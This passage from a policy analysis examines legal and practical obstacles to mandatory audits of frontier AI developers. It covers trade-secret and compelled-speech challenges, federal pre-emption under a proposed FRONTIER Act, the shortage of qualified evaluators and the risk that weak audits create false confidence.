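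Developers could challenge a right of access in court, and trade secrecy would be one of their first arguments. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. The case concerned safety data that a pesticide maker had given the government. The Court held that disclosing the data could be a taking if the government had promised to keep it confidential, but not if the company had submitted it knowing that the law allowed disclosure.

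A legislature can therefore improve its position by announcing the rules before companies submit anything, but this may not be enough. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law under which the state could have published the ingredients of each brand of cigarette. A law that published the exact mix of Heron's training data might face the same objection.

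Confidential access is easier to defend because a secret that only an auditor sees keeps most of its value. Lawmakers can also limit what counts as a secret. Information is generally a trade secret only if it is valuable because competitors do not know it. A rival would gain a lot from Heron's training recipe but very little from learning that Heron had switched off a logging tool twice. Developers might reply that records of failed experiments would save a rival money. This is sometimes true, so someone would have to examine each such claim.

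A different objection is that the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements in advertising if the requirement serves a reasonable purpose and is not too burdensome. Courts apply a stricter test when the government compels opinions. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

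A duty to publish Heron's training compute should be fairly easy to defend, because the figure is a fact. A duty to publish Larkspur's assessment of whether Heron could cause a catastrophe is probably harder to defend, because the assessment is closer to an opinion on a disputed subject. Letting an auditor read existing records compels less speech than either duty. But Illinois will also make a company post the auditor's criticism on its own website, which gives the company an avoidable argument that the law compels its speech. If the auditor or the state published the report instead, the company would not have to say anything.

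xAI has raised both constitutional objections in its suit against AB 2013, California's law on training data. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. That was a preliminary decision and did not finally settle either question. Even a final ruling would say more about public summaries than about confidential audits.

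### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override state laws, and Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It specifically covers state rules requiring developers to give access to a model, its weights, training data, source code or test results for an assessment of catastrophic risk. A state could not then pass its own version of Article 40 for frontier developers.

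Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Developers would gain a single standard. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued for this on the grounds that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This argument is weaker here than for most AI laws, because the audits apply only to very large companies and the states have largely copied one another's texts.

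Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected at the same event to blocking state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". That limit comes from a draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June. Section 9 of the bill they introduced in July has no end date, so his objection applies even more strongly to that bill. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested that Congress should instead match the strongest protections states have adopted.

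Trahan's November outline moves towards Butler's position. It would make the federal rules a floor, so states could keep laws that protect the public more. Illinois could then keep its audit, and another state could add a right for researchers. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling.

The White House has also tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), an executive order of December 2025 told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. A state might give up an audit law to keep the money, but the order itself does not repeal state laws.

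### Whether there are enough evaluators

A right of access is of little use if nobody qualified can exercise it. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act seem to have worried about this, because a very large developer would have to hire a verifier only from a year after the government had licensed one with capacity to take on the work. If no organisation qualified, the duty would never begin. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would also report each year on how many verifiers there were, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were.

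By a rough calculation, the verifiers would need 42 people if seven companies met the threshold for very large developers and each needed six full-time reviewers, as many as METR has at Anthropic. They would need 126 if each company needed 18 reviewers. METR had 20 employees in March 2024. It has since raised enough money to grow, but it competes for specialists with government institutes and the developers themselves. The yearly audits in Illinois would require additional people.

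Independence rules would further reduce the number of people qualified to do assessments, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, and some still own its shares. Under the bill, a verifier could subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists while remaining responsible for the whole. A large accounting firm might hold the licence, check records and controls, and pay a small technical group to test the model. This would make good use of the few qualified specialists, provided the firm understood their findings and did not soften them.

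Goyal and colleagues describe another choice, between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and a larger number of outside auditors with less access but more independence. In their experiments, extra data and computing power sometimes made up for limited access. For some questions, a university group allowed to run many queries could therefore do work that might otherwise require evaluators inside the company.

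Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers, praises the bill for letting competing verifiers improve their methods as the science advances, instead of fixing one testing method in law. But developers would be the verifiers' customers, and may prefer a verifier that is quick and lenient. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved inadequate, but when the risk is a rare catastrophe, that proof might come too late. The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. That would encourage new firms to enter a risky business, but verifiers would have less to lose from careless work than financial auditors, whom investors can sue.

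Some critics of mandatory audits fear that weak ones would create false confidence. An insurer might lower Larkspur's premium because an auditor found that the company "substantially complied" with its framework, without noticing that the framework promised little. Enron also had a clean audit opinion before it collapsed. But without an audit, the insurer would have only Larkspur's word. An audit that lists what the auditor saw, what the company refused to show and which questions remained open should leave a careful reader better informed, even if its conclusion is modest.

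An audit is more likely to create false confidence when it has to support a bigger claim. An auditor can check whether Larkspur kept its logs for as long as it promised. The FRONTIER Act would require much more of a licensed verifier, because it defines acceptable risk as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would have to sign a judgement on this at least twice a year. The lack of settled methods that worried Cotra would be a greater problem here, because the verifier would also have to weigh the risk against benefits such as faster medical research or cheaper software. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that oversight is becoming harder as models grow more powerful.
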